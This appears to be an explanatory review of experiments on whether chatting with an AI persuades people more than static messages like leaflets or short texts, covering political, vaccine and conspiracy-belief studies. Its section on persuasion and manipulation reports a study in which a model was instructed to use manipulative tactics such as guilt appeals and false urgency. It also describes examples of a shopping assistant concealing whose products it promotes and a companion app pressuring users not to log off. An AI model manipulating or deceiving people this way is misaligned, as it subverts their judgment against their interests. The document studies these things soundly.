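# Is live conversational AI more persuasive than one-way automated messaging?

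## What counts as a conversation, what as a broadcast, and how persuasion is measured

Conversational AI is software that replies to what a person says or writes over several turns, where a turn is one message from the person and the reply to it. It usually runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent text. Campaigns, companies and health services can use it to converse with voters, customers or patients in writing or by phone. Older automation could only deliver a static message, meaning a text, recording or video that stays the same whatever the recipient does. The most familiar example is the robocall, a computer-dialed phone call that plays a recorded or synthetic voice (US law has its own definition).

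A live exchange is probably more persuasive on average than a fixed message, once a person is in the conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that a chat moved political opinions 41 to 52 percent further than a 200-word written message did. Some smaller experiments have found no difference, and it is hard to get people into such conversations outside a paid study.

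### From the recorded call to the open conversation

Automation, personalisation and interactivity are easy to confuse because a modern chatbot can have all three. Automation means a machine delivers the message. Personalisation means the sender fits the content to the recipient. Interactivity means the next message depends on what the recipient has said.

| Format | Automated | Personalised | Interactive |
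|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall with a recording | Yes | No | No |
| Mass text message | Yes | Rarely beyond a name | No |
| Personalised one-shot message | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scripted phone menu or button chatbot | Yes | Slightly | Only to the last choice |
| Free chat with an AI | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| AI voice call | Yes | Optional | Yes, in speech |
| Call from a human volunteer | No | Optional | Yes |

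A scripted phone menu falls between a conversation and a broadcast. Some communication researchers call a reply "reactive" if it depends only on the message just before it, and "interactive" if it draws on the whole exchange. Pressing 2 plays the same recording whatever the caller's reason for ringing, while a language model can return to an objection the person raised four messages earlier. Clicking does not turn a static message into a conversation either. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the comparison group flipped over cards on a screen, but the text on the cards stayed the same whatever they did.

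Personalisation is harder to separate from interactivity, since a chat becomes tailored to some degree as soon as the person starts raising objections. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), discusses one well-known experiment, in which GPT-4 argued with believers in conspiracy theories, under both headings. Experimenters can cleanly vary how much the model knows about the person beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues did this by giving some of their models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in later studies also details such as age and party. This advance knowledge added 0.43 points on average on a 100-point opinion scale, while holding a conversation instead of showing a static message added about three. The 0.43 figure excludes any tailoring that happened during the chat.

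An interactive channel can also carry something close to a broadcast. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a chatbot that slipped remarks about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, into conversations on other subjects. The sentences naming the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the policy was the open subject of the chat. So knowing that someone talked to a persuasive AI is not enough to know how much it tried to persuade them.

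### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could in principle resist. Being resistible separates persuasion from coercion, which works through threats or incentives too strong to refuse. Under this definition, persuasion includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a form of manipulation.

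El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line is hard to hold in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same effort to motivate the client, resorts to body shaming. Philosophers have not settled the matter either. The entry on the subject, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), sets out rival accounts, each of which runs into trouble:

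- On one account manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which the target notices and thinks about. Read loosely, it takes in dressing up for a job interview.
- Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, leading someone into a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. Peer pressure need not involve any trick.
- A further group treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion. Most of them claim only that some manipulation works this way, so their account leaves the tricks to someone else.

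The disagreement matters for chatbots because the accounts classify their behavior differently. A shopping assistant that conceals whose products it is promoting fits the trickery view well, while a companion app that sends sulky messages when the user tries to log off looks more like pressure. A useful test for manipulation probably has to cover both.

A recorded call can deceive or frighten people as well as a chatbot can. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that two-way contact adds the chance to adjust a manipulative strategy to the person's replies as they come in. Long exchanges also allow influence in steps too small to notice. Humans can't review more than a fraction of these conversations, whereas anyone can check a robocall's script by listening once.

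The size of an effect on opinion doesn't show whether someone was manipulated. A person who moves 20 points after hearing good evidence has been well served, while a manipulative attempt can wrong its target even if it fails. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish harm in the process (the model tries to subvert someone's judgment) from harm in the outcome (the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interest), and they measured the two separately. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, and others to a model with the same goal but no such instructions. In the public-policy conversations, an AI judge looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model with the instructions and 8.8% of replies from the other.

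Yet on public policy the two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act. Both did better than the static cards. The extra manipulation seems to have had little effect there, though in finance and health the model with manipulative instructions did better on some measures of belief. On public policy, one would have to read the conversations to tell which model was manipulating people, because the changes in opinion don't show it.

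### How an experiment measures persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support closing a town's high street to cars. They recruit 200 residents, who each rate the idea from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Half of them, chosen at random, then chat with a system that argues for the closure. The other half, the control group, chat with the same system about gardening. Both groups start with an average rating of 50. When everyone rates the idea again afterwards, the persuasion group averages 58 and the control group averages 51.

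The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups at the end, which is 7 points. The group that received the argument rose by 8 points, but the control group also rose by 1 without receiving any argument. Random assignment justifies this comparison because, with enough people, the two groups should be similar in age, politics and stubbornness, leaving the argument as the only systematic difference. Researchers can use the ratings taken beforehand to correct for any imbalance that arose by chance. The average doesn't show how the change is spread. Everyone may have moved 7 points, or one person in ten may have moved 70.

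Hackenburg and colleagues used essentially this design with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The design is vulnerable to differential attrition. If people who dislike arguing quit the chat while everyone finishes the reading task, the chat group ends up with a larger share of agreeable people, which biases the comparison. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. The main results held when the researchers reran their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

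Some studies report standardised effect sizes or odds ratios instead of points on a 0–100 scale. A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference. The odds are the number of people for whom the event happened divided by the number for whom it did not. If 40 of 100 people sign a petition after a chat and 25 of 100 sign after reading a leaflet, the odds are 40/60 and 25/75, and the odds ratio is 2, even though the chat produced only 1.6 times as many signatures.

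The same result can look small or very large depending on the unit. Velez and colleagues gave some participants a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income. It moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, which is 0.49 points on their five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's length. When they turned one survey question into a hypothetical yes/no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the same chat shifted 21% of the vote. The 21% counts people who crossed between yes and no, so it isn't comparable to a three-point gain on a 0–100 scale.

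Akbulut and colleagues' "flip in belief" measure has a similar quirk. It records only whether someone crossed the midpoint of the scale, so it counts a move from 48 to 52 but not a larger move from 10 to 45.

Studies also differ in what they measure. Some only ask people to rate how convincing a message seems, which Noels and colleagues class as a proxy, since readers can admire an argument and keep their opinion. Even a real change of opinion may be a poor guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with people who had a neutral chat. But the chatbot versions that most increased support for the petition were not the ones that produced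 the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, these estimates are imprecise and don't rule out a moderate correlation. Still, a format that is better at changing opinions may not be better at changing behaviour.

These figures from survey experiments all measure the effect of a conversation once it takes place, usually because researchers have paid for it. Velez and colleagues emphasize this point. Over eight weeks of roughly ordinary use, their stealth chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation, and four in ten of the people assigned to it never encountered the topic.

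### Compared with what?

The high-street experiment had only one comparison group. It could also have had one group who read a leaflet and finished at 56, and another who talked to a human campaigner and finished at 59. The chatbot, at 58, would then be 7 points better than no persuasion, 2 points better than a leaflet and 1 point worse than a person. A headline could truthfully report any of these differences.

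Comparing a chatbot with a control group that gets no persuasive message shows whether the chatbot has any effect. A campaign that already sends leaflets needs a different test, because leaflets work too. To find out whether the exchange itself adds anything, researchers need a head-to-head comparison that randomly assigns people to a conversation or a static message on the same subject. Comparing AI with a human persuader helps show whether a machine could replace a volunteer or a salesperson. AI can prove more persuasive in that comparison without any interactivity, as when people read one text by an AI and another by a consultant.

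An experiment by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, which Noels and colleagues summarise, shows how much the verdict on AI persuasion can depend on the comparison. About 24% of people who read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read an article by GPT-3, an early language model, and 47% of those who read the human-written original. GPT-3's article was therefore much more persuasive than no article, but slightly less persuasive than the human one. Because both articles were static, the result has no bearing on whether conversation is more persuasive.

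Hackenburg and colleagues found that chats beat the written message by 2.94 points with one model and 3.60 with another. If those gains amount to 41% and 52%, then by the same arithmetic the written message must have moved opinion by about seven points on its own, which is most of the chats' total effect.

The result therefore depends heavily on how good the static message is. In the health experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, where people weighed up two invented food supplements, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already leaned towards. Those cards were written as focus-group reviews, which the researchers suspect participants found more appealing than the analyst opinions and search summaries on the finance and policy cards. Length also matters. The written message in the political experiments was 200 words, about a minute's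 reading, while the chats lasted nine minutes on average. People in the chats were given more arguments and could also answer back, and a simple comparison of the two groups cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

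## Experiments that compare a chat with a written message

At least six research teams have randomly assigned people either to chat with an AI or to read a text on the same subject. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran by far the largest study, found that the chat changed opinions more. Four of the other teams found no reliable difference, and the sixth, with only 43 participants, found a difference on a single self-reported measure. The studies also varied in how closely the text matched the chat. In the largest study, the text was far shorter than the chat. In other studies, readers got the same arguments as the people who chatted, or the same minimum time.

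### A long chat against a short text

Hackenburg and colleagues compared a chat with a written message in two of their three experiments. An AI model (GPT-4o in one experiment, GPT-4.5 in the other) wrote a 200-word case for a political position, which one group of participants read. Other participants discussed a political issue with an AI for up to ten turns. They could stop after two turns and still receive full payment, but they completed seven on average.

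The chat was more persuasive than the text by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 with GPT-4.5. If the two formats were equally persuasive, gaps this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The text alone achieved roughly seven points, so the chats achieved about 10.1 points with GPT-4o and 10.5 with GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 total agrees with the 10.51 points that the researchers report separately for its chats.

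*Science* published the study in December 2025 and corrected its description of the sample size in February 2026. The headline total of 76,977 participants is a poor guide to how many people this result is based on, because it combines all three experiments, including one with 27,605 participants that had no text-only group, and because participants could hold more than one conversation.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, describe an American trial with a similar imbalance. Talking to a GPT-4 chatbot made parents more inclined to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and throat cancers, than reading a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. But the parents also spent substantially longer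 with the chatbot than the brochure, and they answered the final questions in the same sitting.

### The same arguments in both formats

The Elaboration Likelihood Model, a well-known theory of persuasion, holds that people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument. A conversation ought to help, since people have to come up with replies. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this idea in two online experiments in May 2024. One, on immigration, had 1,862 American participants, and the other, on teachers' social and political views in the classroom, had 1,819.

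GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways. Some people read a single generic message, and others read a single message tailored to their background and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn chat in which the model argued its case directly. The fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", based on a counselling technique in which the interviewer draws out the person's own reasons for changing. The researchers predicted that persuasion would increase in that order.

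The generic message, the tailored message and the direct chat all moved opinion by similar amounts, typically 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview, which the researchers had expected to work best, was often the weakest and had no reliable effect on opinions about immigration.

To check that they had varied the format without changing the arguments, Argyle and colleagues had another model summarise in one sentence the case GPT-4 had made to each participant. The summaries were similar in all four conditions, even though the full texts were easy to tell apart. The interviewer also differed in offering no new information or arguments, and worked with whatever the participant brought up. Its poor results suggest that, at least in these experiments, conversation did little to persuade people without arguments.

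The chats had one advantage, which was that conversations about schools made participants more willing to see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. The single messages had no such effect. Argyle and colleagues suspect the topic explains this, since many of the school chats included arguments for tolerance. On immigration, neither format reliably increased respect for the other side.

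Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, studied Americans who had taken a side on whether the country should admit fewer immigrants and tried to move them closer to the middle of a seven-point scale. In August 2025, 287 of them chatted with GPT-4o, 277 read a text, and 283 chatted with a fellow participant who would earn a dollar for changing their mind. The text was a list of ten arguments, five for each side, and the AI and human persuaders could draw on the same list.

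No format was significantly better than another. People moved towards the middle after the AI chat and after reading the text, and the text produced the largest shift. The shift after the human chat was not statistically significant. In an analysis that adjusted for starting positions, the AI chat group finished about 0.13 scale points further from the middle than the group that read the text, a difference of borderline significance.

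This experiment had no untreated group, so the before-to-after changes are hard to interpret by themselves. People who pick an extreme answer once tend to pick a slightly milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. That drift should be about equal in all three groups, so it doesn't bias the comparison between formats.

Participants enjoyed the AI chat more than the text and felt it addressed their individual concerns better. Neither feeling predicted a change of opinion once Walter controlled for how much people thought they had learned and how much they trusted the source. A campaign that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction could easily overestimate how persuasive it is.

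*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared how the two formats affect factual beliefs. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim and rebutting it before they meet it. In the days before the 2024 US presidential election, 5,432 registered voters either read AI-written articles or talked to a chatbot that drew on the same articles. The content rebutted rumours about voter fraud or faulty voter rolls for some voters and covered neutral voting topics for the rest. Everyone then read published articles that spread the rumours, and rated their agreement from 0 to 10.

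Across both formats, prebunking left people's belief in the rumours 0.32 points lower than the neutral content did. The articles worked about as well as the chatbot, although the researchers had predicted a stronger effect from the chatbot. The chatbot appeared to raise confidence in the national election more than the articles did. One analysis puts the articles' effect at 0.02 points and the chatbot's at about 0.20. The difference has a standard error of 0.12, so the data are consistent with the chatbot doing anywhere from slightly worse than the articles to about 0.4 points better.

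That uncertainty arises because Linegar and colleagues assigned 4,808 people to the chatbot and only 624 to the articles, since they mainly wanted a precise estimate for the chatbot. Their chatbot was also more restricted than most. It followed a script covering two rumours, although it could answer questions and respond to objections. The result may not apply to a chatbot that can converse freely.

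The smallest experiment controlled the content most tightly. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented five arguments for recycling or public transport, each with a supporting fact, as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. Nobody could finish the chat until the software had detected all five facts in it. Afterwards, 79% of the chat group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay readers. But in each group, 29% said they were now more inclined to act.

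Each of those two groups had 14 people, so the percentages represent 11 people in one and four in the other. They are also based on participants' own reports of what had changed, which can be wrong. For example, people who played the game thought they had learned less than the essay readers did, but they scored higher on a quiz the next day. The importance result is worth retesting with more people, who would rate importance before and after.

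### The same minimum time

Sehgal and colleagues set the same minimum time for each format in their trial. In March and April 2025 they recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children were eligible for the HPV vaccine and, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. A quarter of the parents received no message. Another quarter read their own country's official vaccine information, which was 589 to 680 words long, and had to stay on the page for at least three minutes.

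The remaining half chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had been instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. One version of the chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other kept each message to three sentences. Before reading or chatting, the parents rated their chances of vaccinating within a year at an average of 27 out of 100, and they gave a new rating afterward.

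| Group | Words from the leaflet or chatbot | Effect on intention, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Share who gave a final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | None | Baseline | – | 90% |
| Official leaflet | 589–680 | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 87% |
| Chatbot, usual style | 821 on average | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 81% |
| Chatbot, short messages | 373 on average | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 | 81% |

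A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals here overlap a great deal, so the trial doesn't show that the leaflet was better than the usual-style chatbot immediately afterwards. But it gives a health service little reason to expect a short chat to work better than a leaflet it already has.

After 15 days, parents who had read the leaflet or used the short-message chatbot still gave higher ratings than untreated parents. After 45 days, only the leaflet's effect remained, at 0.17 standard deviations. No format increased the number of parents who reported a vaccination.

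These later results are less certain than the immediate ones. Sehgal and colleagues recruited fewer parents than they had planned, and only 893 answered the question about intention at 45 days. The chatbot with the larger immediate effect also had no reliable effect at 15 days, while the weaker one still did. This difference has no obvious reason and may well be due to chance.

### A meta-analysis of a different comparison

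Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. The researchers compared eight estimates from single messages with four from interactive exchanges and found no significant difference. (Their own list of studies has seven and five.)

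Each of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis measures how much more persuasive an AI was than a human in the same format, so the result doesn't show whether chat is more persuasive than text. Suppose an AI and a human each move opinion by 7 points with a written message and by 10 points in a conversation. The AI's advantage is zero in both cases, so the meta-analysis would find no difference between the formats, even though conversation is 3 points more persuasive.

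A further calculation by Hölbling and colleagues seems to favour conversation strongly. When they accounted for both the AI model and the topic, the AI's advantage over humans was 0.49 standard deviations larger in interactive studies. They warn that this may be overfitting, where a statistical model has so many adjustable parts that it reproduces quirks of its data. Their model estimated six quantities from 12 results. It also ranked the old GPT-3 models above GPT-4 as persuaders, which is hard to believe. The meta-analysis is useful evidence on whether AI can match human persuaders, but it provides little evidence on whether a chat is more persuasive than a written message.

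### Why the results conflict

The head-to-head experiments differ in many ways, so nobody can isolate one cause of their conflicting results. But some explanations fit much better than others.

| Experiment | What the readers got | What the chat group got | Chat compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200 words | Nine minutes on average | 2.94 and 3.60 points better |
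| Argyle and colleagues | One message | Six turns, a few minutes at most | No reliable difference |
| Walter | A list of ten arguments | Typically four arguments from the list | No reliable difference |
| Linegar and colleagues | Articles on two rumours | A scripted chat based on the articles | Similar on rumours, unclear on trust |
| Sehgal and colleagues | A leaflet, for at least three minutes | A chat, for at least three minutes | No better, and shorter-lived |
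| Alavi and colleagues | An essay with five facts | A chat with the same five facts | Better on one measure of three |

#### Dropouts and forced reading

Differential attrition, such as a few annoyed participants leaving the chat, is a poor explanation for the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Suppose 3.5% of the chat group had left, the highest overall rate in any of their experiments, and nobody had left the text group. To cancel a three-point advantage, the missing people would have had to average more than 70 points below the control group on a 100-point scale.

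Attrition was heavier in the vaccine trial and probably favoured the chatbots. Parents in the chatbot groups had about half the odds of giving a final rating compared with untreated parents, mostly because some opened the survey but never finished the chat. Parents who dropped out had started slightly more hesitant about vaccines than those who stayed. If the most reluctant parents abandoned the chat, the chatbots would look more persuasive than they were. The chatbots still did no better than the leaflet.

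Requiring parents to read the leaflet could have helped it. Almost all who read it said they had done so carefully, which few health departments could expect of a leaflet in a waiting room. But the chat groups also had to stay for three minutes, so the requirement helped both formats. Parents chose to spend 69 seconds longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the leaflet. Outside an experiment, the chatbot might keep people engaged longer once they had started, though the extra time did not make it more persuasive here.

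The election study had the opposite problem, because many people in the chat group hardly chatted. Most of them had to leave the survey for a separate website, and 31% of the group sent fewer than three messages. When Linegar and colleagues excluded these people, along with readers who had spent under five seconds on a page, the overall effect on rumour belief rose from 0.32 to 0.46 points. Roughly this increase would be expected if the people who barely took part were unaffected. So the chatbot may have been more persuasive than the articles for those who used it, which comparing whole groups would partly hide. But the exclusion undoes some of the random assignment, because people who choose to keep chatting may already be easier to persuade.

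#### Sample size

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that the formats are equally persuasive or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect gaps above about 1.5 points, so they would almost certainly have detected a three-point advantage for the chat.

But everything in their experiments had a smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chat was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a text. If the same proportion held in these experiments, where a text moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, the chat would be only 1 to 2 points ahead, and the experiments could not detect a difference in much of that range. So the two studies hardly contradict each other if conversation increases the effect by a percentage, though they do if it adds a fixed number of points.

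The same reasoning doesn't support the chatbot in the vaccine trial. A 41% advantage over the leaflet would have been an effect of about 0.75 standard deviations, but the upper limit of the confidence interval for the better chatbot is 0.65. The estimate for the leaflet is also uncertain, so this isn't conclusive, but chat probably didn't have as large an advantage with these parents as it had in the political experiments. Walter's experiment had fewer than 300 people in each group and can't rule out a modest difference in either direction, although its estimates favour the text.

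#### The quality of the text

The vaccine leaflets came from national health agencies. Linegar and colleagues produced their articles with a prompt that specialists had revised over several rounds. Compared with these, a 200-word message written by a chatbot might seem easy for a chat to outperform.

Weak written messages don't explain the chats' three-point advantage in the political experiments. The short texts in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinion by about seven points, compared with about six points for a single AI-written message in an earlier large experiment that Noels and colleagues describe. Message quality may still help explain why chatbots were no more persuasive than official leaflets.

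The choice of topic may matter more. Argyle and colleagues deliberately picked two of the most divisive issues in American politics and showed people only arguments against their own side. These participants moved by 4 points at most. In the British experiments, which covered hundreds of issues, participants who initially disagreed moved by 15 points in the average chat. When views are as firmly set as the Americans' were, any format will have trouble changing them, and a difference between formats will be hard to see. The Americans also had shorter chats with an older model, so it is difficult to say how much of the gap is due to the topic.

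#### Time and the amount of argument

The explanation that best fits these results is that a long chat delivers more material than a short text. The chat's advantage was clearest in the experiment where it lasted about nine times as long as the reading. When researchers gave both formats the same arguments or the same minimum time, the advantage mostly disappeared.

Giving a chat and a written message the same list of arguments doesn't guarantee that people receive the same number of them. In Walter's experiment, readers saw all ten arguments, while the median AI chat used four from the list and five in total. Half of the ten supported the reader's existing side, so the difference in useful arguments was smaller. The AI could choose what to say and respond to objections in the chat, which roughly made up for using fewer arguments. This is arguably a point in favour of conversation.

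But more argument isn't always better. Within the AI chats, each additional argument was associated with about 0.1 scale points less movement towards the middle. Walter suspects that the later arguments added little new information and irritated people. The model may also have given more arguments to people who were resisting it anyway, which would produce the same pattern. The vaccine chatbots are weak evidence of the opposite. The one that wrote more than twice as many words had the larger immediate effect, but the confidence intervals overlap and the two chatbots also differed in style.

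In the figures from Hackenburg and colleagues, the answer depends heavily on what one counts. Their text takes roughly one minute to read at an ordinary speed of about 200 words a minute.

| | Change in opinion | Time | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | About 7 points | About 1 minute | 7 points |
| Chat | About 10 points | About 9 minutes | 1.1 points |
| What the chat adds | About 3 points | About 8 minutes | 0.4 points |

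The chat shifts opinion more per person, but the text shifts it far more per minute. With nine minutes of public attention in total, a campaign would do better to have nine people read the text, for a combined shift of 63 points, than to have one person chat, for a shift of 10. The chat would be the better choice for a single undecided voter who was happy to talk for nine minutes, because reading the 200-word text would use only a small part of that time.

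Averages per minute are only a rough guide. The nine minutes include the time people spent typing, and a chat that stopped after one minute might have moved them by much more or much less than 1.1 points. A minute of the participant's time also costs the sender a different amount in each format.

The missing comparison is between a chat and a text that takes equally long to read. At the same reading speed, a nine-minute text would be about 1,800 words, enough to set out many more arguments and answer the common objections. If such a text also moved opinion by 10 points, the benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would come from the extra material, and a campaign could get it without a chatbot. The vaccine trial makes that outcome plausible, but its chats were short and its subject was far from party politics. A long text could also persuade less than a short one if readers got bored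 and skimmed it. In that case, the chat's advantage might be that it holds people's attention for nine minutes.

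## Which features of a conversation do the persuading

A nine-minute chat is longer than a 200-word text, and it also lets the AI ask questions, answer objections and build some rapport. Different researchers have credited each of these three features with the chat's extra persuasive effect. Their explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments can distinguish between some of them.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
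|---|---|
| Deeper thinking | People move more when they have time to weigh each message, and the change lasts |
| Answers to objections | Evidence aimed at a person's own reasons works better than the same amount of general evidence |
| Personal tailoring | Knowing someone's views and background in advance helps a lot |
| Rapport and listening | An AI that draws people out, or seems human, does better than one that lectures |
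| Volume of information | More claims persuade more, and limiting an AI's output removes its advantage |
| Real-time adjustment | Choosing each reply by the person's reactions works better than a fixed approach |

More than one of these explanations can be true, since a chatbot that answers five objections also supplies five more pieces of information. The evidence is strongest for the amount of information, at least for changing opinions; getting people to act seems to work differently.

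### Facts against technique

In the 2025 British study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions. In one set, they told the AI only to be as persuasive as possible. Most of the others specified a technique, such as telling stories or pointing out that similar people already agreed. Telling the AI to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when it was told only to be persuasive.

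Two well-regarded techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out a person's views at length before offering any argument.

The researchers then measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false. Instructions that produced more claims changed opinions more, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The newer of two versions of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 when given other instructions. Across all the chatbot versions in the study, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

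This is still a correlation across versions of a chatbot. An instruction to use facts may also change the tone and structure of what the AI writes. The estimated correlation across the eight instructions was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. A better test would change only the amount of information.

### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came close to running that test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI models and human persuaders argued for positions on ten British policy questions in typed conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI.

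The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and earned a bonus based on their performance relative to the AI. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points in the main analysis, which pooled three experiments.

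Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, their results were one point better, which could easily be chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

The researchers also tested throughput, the number of words a persuader delivers in a given time, by holding some of the AI's conversations to the debaters' message length and typing speed.

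| Persuader | Words per message | Wait for a reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The slowed AI had no lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed conversations had as many turns as the fast ones, but the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, about twice as much as their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat.

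So the AI's advantage over skilled humans depended on how much it could write and how quickly. The experiment can't show which of these mattered, because it shortened the messages and delayed them at the same time. People may get bored waiting a minute and a half for three sentences, even good ones. Testing one AI that sends short messages instantly and another that sends long messages slowly would separate the two effects.

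The number of claims also explains less of the effect than it first appears to. Slowing the AI removed 25 claims and reduced the effect by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim. With the remaining 12 claims, the effect was still nearly ten points. Either the first dozen claims account for most of the effect, or much of it has nothing to do with the number of claims.

The debaters' figures also suggest that the number of claims is not all that matters. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about three before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The slowed AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive, or the AI's long delays may have put people off and offset the effect of its additional claims.

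Still, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers put both in the same model, so length alone is probably not the explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might help: each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or more claims may make it likelier that one suits the person. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

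### The person's own reasons

Knowing about the person beforehand added only 0.43 points in the 2025 study, even though it should let an AI manage with a shorter list if a long list works partly by luck. Hackenburg and colleagues tried putting the person's details into the AI's instructions, training the AI on conversations that included such details, and using the details to select the AI's replies. None of these methods added more than one point, while instructing the AI to use facts added about 2.3.

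This is evidence against compiling voter profiles, but it is only weak evidence on whether answering objections persuades people, because the AI could do that without any advance information. The AI may have gotten most of the information it needed from the first couple of messages.

The best evidence that answering objections matters comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a GPT-4 chatbot responded to the particular evidence each believer found convincing, and belief fell substantially. Many psychologists have argued that conspiracy beliefs meet emotional needs, which would make believers nearly immune to facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too shallow and too general. According to MIT's Sloan business school, Pennycook concluded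 that evidence matters more than researchers had thought, provided it relates to what people actually believe.

A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, varied the features of these dialogues in eight groups, with 1,297 participants in total. The chatbot still reduced belief in the following cases:

- The researchers told people that the AI was trying to change their minds.
- They asked people to debate the AI.
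- The AI gave factual information without otherwise trying to persuade.
- The AI kept its messages concise.

The dialogues failed only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Facts therefore seem necessary, at least for changing this kind of belief. The concise version also worked, which is some evidence against the idea that sheer volume of information persuades people. But with roughly 160 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in persuasion.

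To find out whether the evidence has to fit the person, researchers would need to compare it with equally good evidence chosen for someone else, rather than remove all the evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* provides a partial test. In the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, American adults who suspected a conspiracy had a five-turn chat with an AI. Afterwards, their belief was 0.38 standard deviations lower than that of a control group. Some of the control group had read a fact sheet about the attack, but others had chatted about something irrelevant, so the figure doesn't isolate the difference between a chat and a fact sheet.

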